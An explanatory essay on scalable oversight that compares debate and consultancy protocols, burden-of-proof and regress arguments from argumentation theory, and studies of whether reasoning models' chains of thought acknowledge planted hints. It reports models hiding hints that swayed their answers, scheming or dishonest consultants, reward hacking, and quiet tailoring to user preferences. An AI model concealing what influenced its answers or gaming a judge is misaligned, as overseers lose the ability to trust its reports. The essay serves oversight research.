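# Interrogating an AI system's stated reasons in debate and cross-examination protocols

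## Debate, consultancy and questioning as ways to oversee a stronger model

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks where the overseer is less capable or less knowledgeable than the system. A model gives an answer and reasons that the overseer could not have produced, and the overseer must accept or reject the answer. Debate and consultancy are two sets of rules for getting more information from the model, or from a second model, before that decision. Researchers call the overseer the judge, who can be a person or a weaker model standing in for one.

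Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, say that users of large language models (LLMs) already encounter cases such as derivations with many steps and audits of long schedules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of drafting a law or contract, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Someone has to be sure of every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract for one training example is far too expensive.

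The same problem arises when companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what scores well. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model an unreliable expert, meaning one that has access to the truth but may not report it.

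### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second model of equal strength find faults in the first model's answers. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one model's gain is the other's loss, so each model tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

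These rules don't reward honesty directly. Honesty is supposed to come out of the competition, which will only happen if Irving and colleagues' central claim holds, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a lying model tends to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training pushes both models towards the truth. They treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

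"AI safety via debate" uses the running example of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater thinks that no further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters don't list every consideration about beaches and February weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

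The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies that is far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path down the tree and ends at something small enough to judge. Similarly, in the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but two copies of the program can play the game out from that move, and the novice can count the score at the end.

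A single path through a debate's argument tree is good evidence only if strong players chose it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, described one debater as holding the tree in mind while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can trust the whole tree, assuming the searcher was trying to find a flaw and was able to. If the searcher is lazy or incompetent, a bad argument can look sound.

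To keep the debate to a single line of argument, the 2018 rules let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debating instead penalises whoever leaves an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find their rule unnatural, since a judge may still believe a moving argument after a weaker one made alongside it has been refuted. The rule also fits badly with cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, where no single piece has to be right. They suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

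"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw a digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to commit to its false label at the start, and on 74.4% if the liar could change its story. Holding a debater to its story evidently matters a good deal. Later researchers built on that with cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating, and their answers are checked for agreement.

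### Consultancy, where nobody argues back

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. One expert, the consultant, argues to a judge for one of two possible answers. The judge and consultant take turns, and the judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. The experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, so half the time the consultant has to defend the wrong one.

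In this study, consultancy differed from debate in that the consultant had no opponent. Judges could question both consultants and debaters, and the consultant got double the length limits so that judges read about as much per round either way. But if a consultant leaves out a passage that refutes the case, the judge has to guess that the passage exists and ask for it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set up the two protocols differently, having the judge question the consultant but only read the debates.

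Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which arguing outright for false answers stands in for the subtler dishonesty that training might produce by accident. Zhang and colleagues observe that consultancy also has the structure of ordinary use, where one person questions one model about one answer. But an ordinary model isn't instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and this difference affects how much experiments with consultants can show.

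### Who chooses the answer

In an assigned-role protocol, the experimenter tells the model which answer to defend. The prompt typically forbids the model to concede or abandon its statement before the end, as the debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does. In an open-role protocol, the model picks the answer itself.

In the 2018 debate game, both debaters could choose which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that neither had to lie, because developers then avoid explicitly training a model to deceive. In their image experiment, they still assigned one debater to lie, which was a good way to test the game. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well should learn it. A deployed system would not need to assign a debater to lie.

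Some protocols fall between debate and consultancy. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater argues for the answer the model would have given anyway, and the other must oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) go further in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it, without having to offer its own.

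Consultancy also has an open form. In Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*, the consultant picks a side and justifies it, and is rewarded according to how likely the judge thinks that side is to be correct. For a new question, the side the consultant picks becomes the final answer. If the best case for the truth is more convincing to the judge than the best case for the falsehood, a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible will choose the truth, even if it is scheming. If the two cases are equally convincing, this argument fails, and a scheming consultant can be wrong every time, whereas one with a randomly assigned side leaves the judge at 50% accuracy. Roger replies that anyone who knew they were in that situation should flip a coin instead of using the AI.

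Everything therefore depends on whether true claims are more convincing than false ones when nobody argues back. A commenter under Roger's post doubted that they are. The commenter argued that one can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one may well accept it, but comparing the two would help the judge see which is correct. The doubt seems justified for hard questions, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced by open consultants who had picked the correct answer and by those who had picked a wrong one, though these consultants had not been trained for the role.

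Another commenter defended random assignment. If a consultant picks the right answer 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by blindly deferring to it, without supervising anything. Starting from even odds makes it possible to see how much information the protocol itself gave the judge.

### Training a model and checking an answer

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models. The judge's verdicts are the reward, and after enough games the model should open with answers that would survive a debate. A user can then take the opening answer and skip the debate. Since human judges are slow and costly, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them in most games. No individual transcript has to prove anything, as long as the transcripts push the model in the right direction on average.

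Checking a single answer is harder, because the person relying on the verdict has only that exchange to go on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement that uses human judgments during training. Once the system is in use, the debate runs without humans, and the first model's output stands unless the second points out a flaw. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and Hilton (2025) imagine using debate to make an AI research agent honest before deployment, then continuing to train it afterwards so that it stays honest.

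Results from debate training are still scarce. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained on feedback from other AI models. Such models may keep learning to please the judge while their answers get worse. Under debate, accuracy on held-out problems stayed at its peak as training continued, though the absolute effect was small. Most experiments prompt existing models to play the roles, without further training, and measure how often the judge is right. Kenton and colleagues present this as a proxy, since the theory gives guarantees only for debaters whose training has converged.

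### The analogy with interactive proofs

That theory borrows from the study of interactive proofs in computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing time that a statement is true. The verifier corresponds to the judge. A good protocol is complete, meaning that the verifier usually accepts a true statement that is honestly defended, and sound, meaning that the verifier rarely accepts a false one, whatever the prover tries.

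With two debaters, each property protects the honest side against any opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a definition with two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the statement is true and the first debater plays honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever the second debater does. If the statement is false and the second debater plays honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever the first debater does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*.

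How hard a question can such a game settle? Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*. "Fast" here means that its running time grows only polynomially, for example as the square or the cube, with the length of the question *q*. A judge working alone computes *H(q)*, and that covers the class of problems called P. Let one model supply evidence *x* for the judge to check, and the answer is yes when some *x* makes *H(q, x)* true, which gives the larger class NP. Add an opponent who replies with *y*, and the answer is yes when

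∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

that is, when Alice has some move that survives every reply of Bob's. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory even if it has to run for an exponentially long time.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check an answer it couldn't work out alone. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this for about *n* rounds until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For *n* = 100, the range contains roughly 10³⁰ numbers, but the judge only has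 to do a hundred rounds of addition and subtraction and one primality test. If Alice's first counts are correct, Bob has no winning reply.

However, Alice has to produce correct counts and Bob has to spot the wrong half, and the best method Irving and colleagues knew for such counting takes time exponential in *n*. The claim that debate reaches PSPACE therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly before a judge who never makes mistakes. Real models are nowhere near that, and the 2018 paper offers the result only as an analogy. The result shows that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit the system.

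A single prover can also reach PSPACE, by a theorem of 1992, but the proof needs the problem written out in exact mathematical form. The proof fails when the computation has to consult a black box, such as a person's judgment of whether a clause is fair, while the corresponding result for debate still holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, think debate may require too much, since it assumes two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. They build single-prover protocols for narrower cases, including those where a few mistaken human judgments would not change the final result.

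The two games Alice and Bob play require different things of a challenger. In the vacation game, Bob names Bali and has to defend it, while in the prime-counting game he says which half is wrong and never gives the right count. A judge facing a consultant may make no claims and only ask questions. The first thing to settle about any of these protocols is whether asking questions is enough and what a judge may conclude from the replies.

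Protocols also differ on who wins when neither side can settle the point. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only after a successful argument that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise a debater could avoid every hard question by claiming not to know. Zhang and colleagues have the judge reject any claim still undecided when the rounds run out.

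Another question is whether judges decide better as a result. Beating consultancy is modest evidence that they do, because a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is probably a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A more demanding test is to compare the results with those of the same judge answering alone.

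## Asking for a reason, objecting, and making a rival claim

A tenant asks an AI model for the last day she can give notice. The model answers, "30 September. The lease ends on 31 December, and clause 14 requires three months' notice." She can't tell whether this is right. She, or a second model arguing against the first, can challenge the answer in four ways, which differ in how much the challenger has to defend.

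| Challenge | Example | What the challenger asserts | What would refute the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for reasons | "Why three months?" | Nothing. The challenger only asks why anyone should believe the claim. | Nothing. The model can answer or fail to answer. |
| Unlocated objection | "There is a mistake in that argument." | The argument contains an error somewhere. | Showing that every step is sound |
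| Located objection | "Clause 14 covers notice from the landlord, not from the tenant." | This particular step is wrong. | Showing that this step is sound |
| Rival claim | "The last day is 31 October." | A different answer is right. | Showing that 31 October is wrong, for instance by proving 30 September |

A request for reasons can be silly or badly timed, but it can't be refuted, because the person making it hasn't claimed that anything is true. The argumentation theorist van Laar uses the philosopher John Searle's classes of speech act to distinguish doubts from denials. Doubts belong with directives, such as questions and requests for an argument, while denials belong with assertives, which put something forward as true.

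An unlocated objection is easy to make and can take a lot of work to refute. The lease answer has only three steps (the end date, the notice period and the subtraction), and the model could defend them all in a minute. If an argument has ten thousand steps, a one-sentence objection can force the model to defend every one of them. But an honest challenger may be unable to offer anything more specific, for example when a debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't find the flaw.

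A located objection narrows the dispute to one step. In the prime-counting game, Bob makes one in every round when he says which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Outside mathematics, a correct located objection doesn't show that the answer is wrong. For example, clause 14 may cover only landlords while clause 15 gives tenants the same three months. The model's argument is then bad, but a judge who rejects its date because of the objection rejects a correct answer.

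A challenger who makes a rival claim has to defend a complete answer. Both answers may be wrong. If clause 15 requires six months, the last day was 30 June, so refuting 31 October does not establish 30 September. Refuting one answer establishes the other only when there are just two candidates. A conclusive case for 31 October would show that the model's argument had gone wrong somewhere, but not where.

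*The Ways Of Criticism* (2010) sorts critical reactions by four features, one of which is their focus. A challenger can focus on a premise ("Does the lease really end in December?") or on the connection between a premise and the conclusion ("Why does clause 14 settle the matter?"). Questions about connections are much harder to bring to an end.

### Commitment stores and the burden of proof

Argumentation theorists tell these challenges apart by tracking the statements each speaker is committed to. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed studying argument through formal dialogue games. One set of rules determines what a player may say next, given what the players have said so far. Another governs each player's commitment store, a running list of the statements the player has to stand by. One of Hamblin's games, the "Why-Because system with questions", includes a move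 for demanding a reason. In Jim Mackenzie's later games, this move has the form "Why is it supposed to be that P?", or "Why P?" for short.

After the lease answer, the model's store contains the deadline, the end date and the three-month notice period, and the tenant's store is empty. If she asks "Why three months?", her store stays empty, but the model has to add a reason or withdraw its statement about the notice period. If she says that clause 14 covers only landlords, that statement goes into her store, and the model may ask her why she believes it.

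*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews games in which two or more players try to resolve a difference of opinion by persuading each other. In one family of these games, asking why counts as an attack, as does making a claim or giving a reason, while conceding a claim counts as surrender.

The commitment stores don't record beliefs. Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a person says and does, and he attributes the second view to Hamblin. A judge can therefore maintain the stores using only the transcript.

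A commitment store is of little use if players can withdraw their commitments whenever they like. In Hamblin's Why-Because game, either player can keep replying "no commitment", and an opponent who was building a case on the earlier statement can no longer rely on it. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) describes a permissive and a rigorous form of persuasion dialogue, which differ in how freely players may retract statements. Freedom to retract helps liars, as it did in the image experiment by Irving and colleagues.

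The stores show who has claimed what, but a judge also needs a burden of proof, a rule that determines which party loses if nobody shows anything further. The game's designer has to choose this rule. *Burden of Proof in a Hamblin System* recommends Hamblin's system partly because it is simple enough to work with different burden-of-proof rules.

In pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the burden of proof depends on the kind of dispute. In a non-mixed dispute, one party has a standpoint and the other only doubts it. In a mixed dispute, both have standpoints, so both have a burden of proof, as van Laar and Krabbe note. Suppose the lease turns out to be illegible. If the tenant has claimed that the deadline is 31 October, her claim loses its support, as does the model's. If she has only asked questions, she has no claim to defend. Van Laar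 and Krabbe concentrate on opponents who only question a standpoint, and ask what obligations, if any, they have.

### Leading, clarifying and repeated questions

A tenant who asks the model "Doesn't clause 14 apply only to landlords?" is asking a leading question, which is effectively a located objection. The model can show that she is wrong by replying that the clause names tenants too, but she can then say that she was only asking. To prevent this, a judge can tell her to assert the point or drop it. "Why did you ignore clause 15?" is worse, because the model can't answer it directly without conceding that it ignored the clause. Logicians call this the fallacy of many questions, and Hamblin used his dialogue games to analyse fallacies of this sort.

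A clarifying question asks what the claim is. The tenant might ask whether the landlord has to receive her notice by 30 September or she only has to post it by then. She isn't asking for a reason, because neither answer would support the date. Wanderer, in *Brandom's Challenges*, mentions a related act, querying, in which someone asks whether a speaker stands by a claim. A clarifying question can still expose an error, because the reply commits the model to a more exact statement, which is easier to refute. If the model answers that posting is enough but the lease requires receipt, the tenant can object to that specific statement.

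The first time the tenant asks "How do you know?", she is plainly requesting a reason. By the tenth time, she still hasn't asserted anything, but she seems to be rejecting whatever she hears. How much the repetition matters depends on what happens if the model stops answering. Wanderer distinguishes requests for reasons from strict challenges. A request implies no ground for doubt, and the speaker may be free to ignore it. A strict challenge does imply a ground for doubt, so silence counts the same as a poor defence. A judge who marks the model down for every unanswered question therefore treats each request as a strict challenge, even though the tenant has offered no ground for doubt.

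### The regress argument

Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, illustrates the problem with two speakers, Abe and Bea. Abe says it looks like rain tomorrow. Bea asks, "Why think that's true?" Abe says the weatherman said so, and Bea repeats the question. Abe says he saw the weatherman on television, and she repeats it again.

Ancient sceptics built an argument on this pattern, now known as the Agrippan trilemma. As Cìntora (2011), in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams' Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism*, sets it out, Abe can keep giving reasons for ever, stop at a statement that he doesn't support, or argue in a circle. None of these justifies what he said, so the sceptics recommended suspending judgment. When a judge has to decide whether to accept a model's claim, the argument takes this form:

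- Asking for a reason costs the questioner nothing.
- The questioner can ask for a reason for every reason that the model gives.
- The judge cannot accept a claim while a question about it, or about one of the reasons for it, is unanswered.
- Therefore, a questioner can block any claim for ever.

If the conclusion is right, the protocol has perfect soundness, since no false claim gets through, but no completeness, since no true claim does either. The judge therefore learns nothing from seeing a claim fail. Denying any one of the three premises is enough to avoid this conclusion. One natural way to do so is to require challengers to back up their challenges, but other ways put no duty on the challenger.

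#### Default entitlement

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that an unanswered question is not always enough to block a claim. As Wanderer presents his account, speakers are entitled by default to what they assert, and other people may repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. In return, the speaker must defend the claim against any appropriate challenge, either by giving a supporting claim or by deferring to someone else who made the same claim. A successful challenge suspends the entitlement until the speaker does so.

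Brandom also holds that a challenge can itself be challenged, and a speaker who shows that it was inappropriate recovers entitlement to the original claim without giving further reasons. He suggests that the simplest way to build this into a language is to require every challenge to be an assertion. A bare request for reasons would then not suspend entitlement to a claim, and the challenger would have to assert something incompatible with it.

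Wanderer points out that an incompatible assertion, like a challenge, leads a third party who is keeping score to stop treating the first claim as established. It is less obvious that an incompatible assertion obliges the first speaker to reply, although he argues that it can. The judge in a debate is such a scorekeeper, so if two models state different answers and ignore each other, the judge already has a reason not to treat either answer as established.

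Michael Williams defends a similar view in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001). He compares it to a legal system that presumes innocence and makes the accuser prove guilt. In passages that Cìntora quotes, Williams says that an appropriate challenge has to cite a reasonable and relevant way the claim could be wrong. He thinks the sceptic's argument relies on an unstated requirement that nobody may responsibly believe anything without already having evidence to cite. Under this requirement, challengers may always ask for evidence and claimants must always produce it, and Williams blames that asymmetry for the regress.

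Cìntora replies that the asymmetry is natural, since only the claimant claims to know something. Moving the burden of proof to the challenger doesn't justify the claim. It could also protect nonsense, because a community of creationists could declare every challenge to its core beliefs unreasonable and go on believing them.

This objection seems to deserve more weight in AI oversight than in ordinary conversation. People can often take each other's word because most speakers have no reason to lie and would lose something if caught. The same trust isn't justified for a model that learned to please its raters. If its claims stand until someone has grounds against them, its best-hidden errors will stand too. However, a designer can adopt one half of the view without the other, by requiring the model to argue for its answer from the start, with no default entitlement, and then requiring a challenger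 to give some ground for each further challenge.

#### Facts that the judge can check

Bronner denies that every reason leads to a further question. Suppose he says his pocket watch is broken, and someone asks why they should believe it. He shows them the visibly broken watch. He has defended his claim without making another one, and nobody can ask him to justify the watch, because a watch is neither true nor false. What a speaker shows needn't be conclusive. An empty cookie jar and a trail of crumbs leading to Billy's room are a good defence of the claim that Billy has been eating the cookies again.

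He also discusses an anecdote in which a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did play it from memory, and the man called him a liar. Steuermann could have settled the matter by playing some for him.

In the lease example, the model can direct the tenant to clause 14. This ends the questioning about what the clause says if she can read the lease herself. Otherwise, the model's quotation is another assertion, and she can ask why she should believe it.

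Bronner admits two limits to his reply. He claims it works only where the senses provide evidence. Someone defending a mathematical claim can't escape further questions by asking the listener to "entertain" premises instead of asserting them, a move he calls "a cheap trick". The second limit is more serious. Bea could ask Abe, "Why think that's relevant?" If Abe replies that the weatherman is trained to predict the weather, she can ask the same question again. Showing her something doesn't help, because she can ask why that is relevant too. Likewise, the tenant can read every word of clause 14 and still ask why it governs her case.

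The prime-counting game avoids this problem because arithmetic determines how each count bears on the total. The only open questions are whether particular counts are true, and the judge can test the last of these. Arguments about a lease, or about choosing between Alaska and Bali, have no such agreed structure. Checkable facts can therefore stop the regress completely only where the parties already agree on how the parts of an argument bear on its conclusion.

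#### Limiting the questions, or living with the regress

Limiting the number of rounds protects a true claim only if the judge may accept the claim with some questions still open. If the judge must reject the claim whenever the last question is unanswered, the questioner can block it by asking "why" until the rounds run out. Under a limit, each idle "why" does use up a round that could have gone to a better question, but a questioner who wins when the rounds run out has no need for a better question.

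Other philosophers accept the regress but think it is harmless. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009), Michael Rescorla defends the principle that speakers must support any assertion that someone challenges, and argues that the resulting regress is not a problem. Peter Klein, whose view Bronner describes, thinks that an infinite chain of reasons is necessary for maximal justification but not for knowledge. These positions may be fine for two people talking, who can stop whenever they like, but they are less help to a judge, who has to give a verdict and needs to know how many reasons are enough.

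### Doubting an expert without an alternative

Suppose the tenant asks the model the same question the next day, and this time it answers 31 October. She now has good reason to distrust both answers, but she can't say which step went wrong or what the right date is. If the rules required her to defend a rival date or name the faulty step, she would have to make something up or keep quiet, even though her doubt has a sounder basis than many rival claims do.

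According to *Motivated Doubts* (2014), Walton's theory of criticism assumes that an opponent either asks a critical question without giving any reasoning or gives reasoning to defend an opposite position. The paper argues for an option in between. The tenant seems to need that option, because she has a reason for her doubt but no date of her own to defend.

Cìntora borrows a case from the philosopher Crispin Wright that makes the same sort of doubt more precise. In a drug trial, half the volunteers take a placebo and half take a pill that inverts their colour vision, and nobody knows who got which. One volunteer looks at a wall that appears red. He has no more reason to think his vision is faulty than to think it is normal, but he still shouldn't conclude that the wall is red.

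Cìntora goes further and asks why having no evidence about one's eyesight shouldn't undermine the conclusion just as evenly balanced evidence does. The two cases seem too different to treat alike. The volunteer knows that half the people in the trial see inverted colours, and Williams could accept that as a relevant way of being wrong. Someone can ask "How do you know?" without having any such possibility in mind.

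The regress argument therefore shows at most that a challenger needs some reason for doubt. It doesn't show that the challenger must locate the error, let alone supply the right answer. But the reason does have to concern the claim in question, as it does when a challenger points out that the model gave a different date yesterday. The general fact that models make mistakes isn't enough, because it would block every answer any model gave, just as endlessly asking "why" would.

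### Critical questions and the Carneades model

There is also a middle position, that some questions need backing and others don't. It starts from argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument that support a conclusion without proving it. In an argument from expert opinion, for instance, someone cites an expert's statement as a reason to believe it. Theorists attach a list of critical questions to each scheme, such as whether the expert is reliable. Godden and Walton (2007) report that, on standard accounts, an argument that successfully fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to an objector.

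Walton and Godden, in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, list the connection between critical questions and the burden of proof among the field's unsolved problems. Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, describe one theory in which asking a critical question is enough to shift the burden back, and a rival theory in which the questioner must also support the question with evidence.

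In Carneades, a computational model of argument, each theory is right about some questions. Gordon and Walton represent critical questions as extra premises of an argument and distinguish three kinds of premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the arguer. A presumption holds until someone questions it, and then the arguer has to support it. An exception defeats the argument only if the questioner shows that it applies. As a result, the party who has to prove the conclusion doesn't have to prove everything that bears on it.

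Suppose the model defends its date by citing a letter from a solicitor. The tenant asks whether the solicitor had read the signed lease or only a draft. This could reasonably count as a presumption, so her question alone would oblige the model to find out. She then asks whether the landlord was paying the solicitor to mislead her. Anyone could ask that about any expert, so it makes more sense as an exception, and the letter should still support the date until she has some evidence of bribery.

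Carneades thus gives up the premise that a questioner never has to support a question, but only for questions about exceptions. Questions about presumptions still need no support, and the reasons that answer them may be open to critical questions of their own. The chain ends when the parties reach statements that they accept, but the model can't guarantee that they will.

Somebody also has to sort the questions before the exchange begins. Lawyers know from long experience what a party to a contract dispute may take for granted. A new kind of AI-generated research may have no such experience behind it, and a mistake in the sorting could let a false claim through or block a true one. Sorting still seems a better starting point than a single rule for all questions, because it lets the tenant ask about the draft without letting her accuse the solicitor without grounds.

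### Where debate and consultancy fall

Consultancy is close to a non-mixed dispute. Only the consultant has a standpoint to defend, and the judge can simply ask for reasons. The regress argument has little force here, because the judge gains nothing by asking forever and can stop at any time. The judge is more likely to stop too soon. A consultant with a false answer only has to withstand the questions that a less knowledgeable judge thinks to ask.

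In debate, the questioner may be an opponent who is rewarded for winning and can exploit the ability to ask "why" without asserting anything. The 2018 version of debate mostly avoids this by making the opponent assert something. Bob makes a rival claim in the vacation game and objects to specific points in the prime-counting game. When there are only two possible answers, as in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, objecting is nearly the same as making a rival claim, because anything that counts against one answer counts in favour of the other.

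Other versions require less of the challenger. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' protocol may disagree with a solution without having an alternative, so a critic in the tenant's position could take part. Protocols also place the burden of proof differently. In the arrangement Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for systems already in use, the first model's output stands unless the second points out a flaw, which is close to default entitlement. Zhang and colleagues have the judge reject whatever is still undecided at the end. Under that rule, endless questioning can defeat a true claim unless the questioner loses something by asking or the questions lead to facts the judge can check.

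## Whether a stated reason is the model's actual reason

When the tenant asks "Why three months?" and the model cites clause 14, she may want to know whether the clause supports the answer, which she can check by reading the lease. Or she may want to know whether clause 14 led the model to answer 30 September, which she can't learn from the lease. The model might have assumed three months because many leases require it, then found a clause to cite. If clause 14 does apply to her, it is a good reason for the answer, even though the model didn't use it to get there. If the model instead reached its answer by misreading clause 14, then the clause is its actual reason but doesn't support the answer.

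Human experts often give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. An engineer may tell at once from a drawing of a footbridge that a beam is too thin, because she has seen hundreds of bridges. To convince her client, she writes out a calculation of the loads, which the client can check without her experience. If the calculation is right, the beam is too thin, even though she didn't reach her conclusion that way. She is still being honest, as long as she doesn't claim that she did.

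Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found the same thing in debates between people. They concluded that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from their actual reason for a belief, a mismatch they had considered as a possible sign of dishonesty. Experts reason with concepts and shortcuts learned from experience. A layperson who lacks these needs either a justification of each shortcut or a longer argument that avoids them. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson can verify step by step. A judge who rejected every argument that differed from the debater's actual reason would therefore reject many honest ones.

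Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing to the reader. Zhang and colleagues warn that explanations optimised for plausibility may mislead users. Neither property establishes that the reason supports the claim, since a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link, across models and datasets, between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

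### Planting a cue

Nobody can directly compare a model's explanation with its real reasoning, because nobody knows what that reasoning was. Experimenters instead introduce a possible influence themselves, by asking a question and then asking it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

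Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using models that wrote out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), some of their cues were patterns in where the right answers to example questions appeared, while others attributed an answer to an authority. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

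Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), in a review of earlier studies, describes these models as more faithful than other models but far from perfect. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

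Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five were in words, and models switched to the suggested option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in those cases and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

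| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
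| All five hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint about what a professor believed. The keyword search counted any reference to the professor's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Because the percentages depend so much on the definition of acknowledgment, the exact figures don't mean much. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference. By either method, between a sixth and a third of the answers that a hint had changed came with reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, and larger models weren't reliably better.

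A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. However, the prompt asked only for a choice of option, so brevity could account for some of the gap.

Whether a model mentions a hint does not reliably show whether the hint influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at one option and find considerations that decide its answer. An explanation that gave those considerations but omitted the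 opinion would be incomplete, but it would still give real reasons for the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are genuine by altering its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after most of its reasoning is deleted, it probably didn't need the deleted part to produce that answer. How much the reasoning affected the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

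In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. They counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to those preferences, not just a mention of them. The evidence was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. For every model, such decisions appeared less often when the preference had to be inferred from raw material, and less often when the evidence came through a tool. Yet the answers followed the preference between 43% and 58% of the time under all four conditions.

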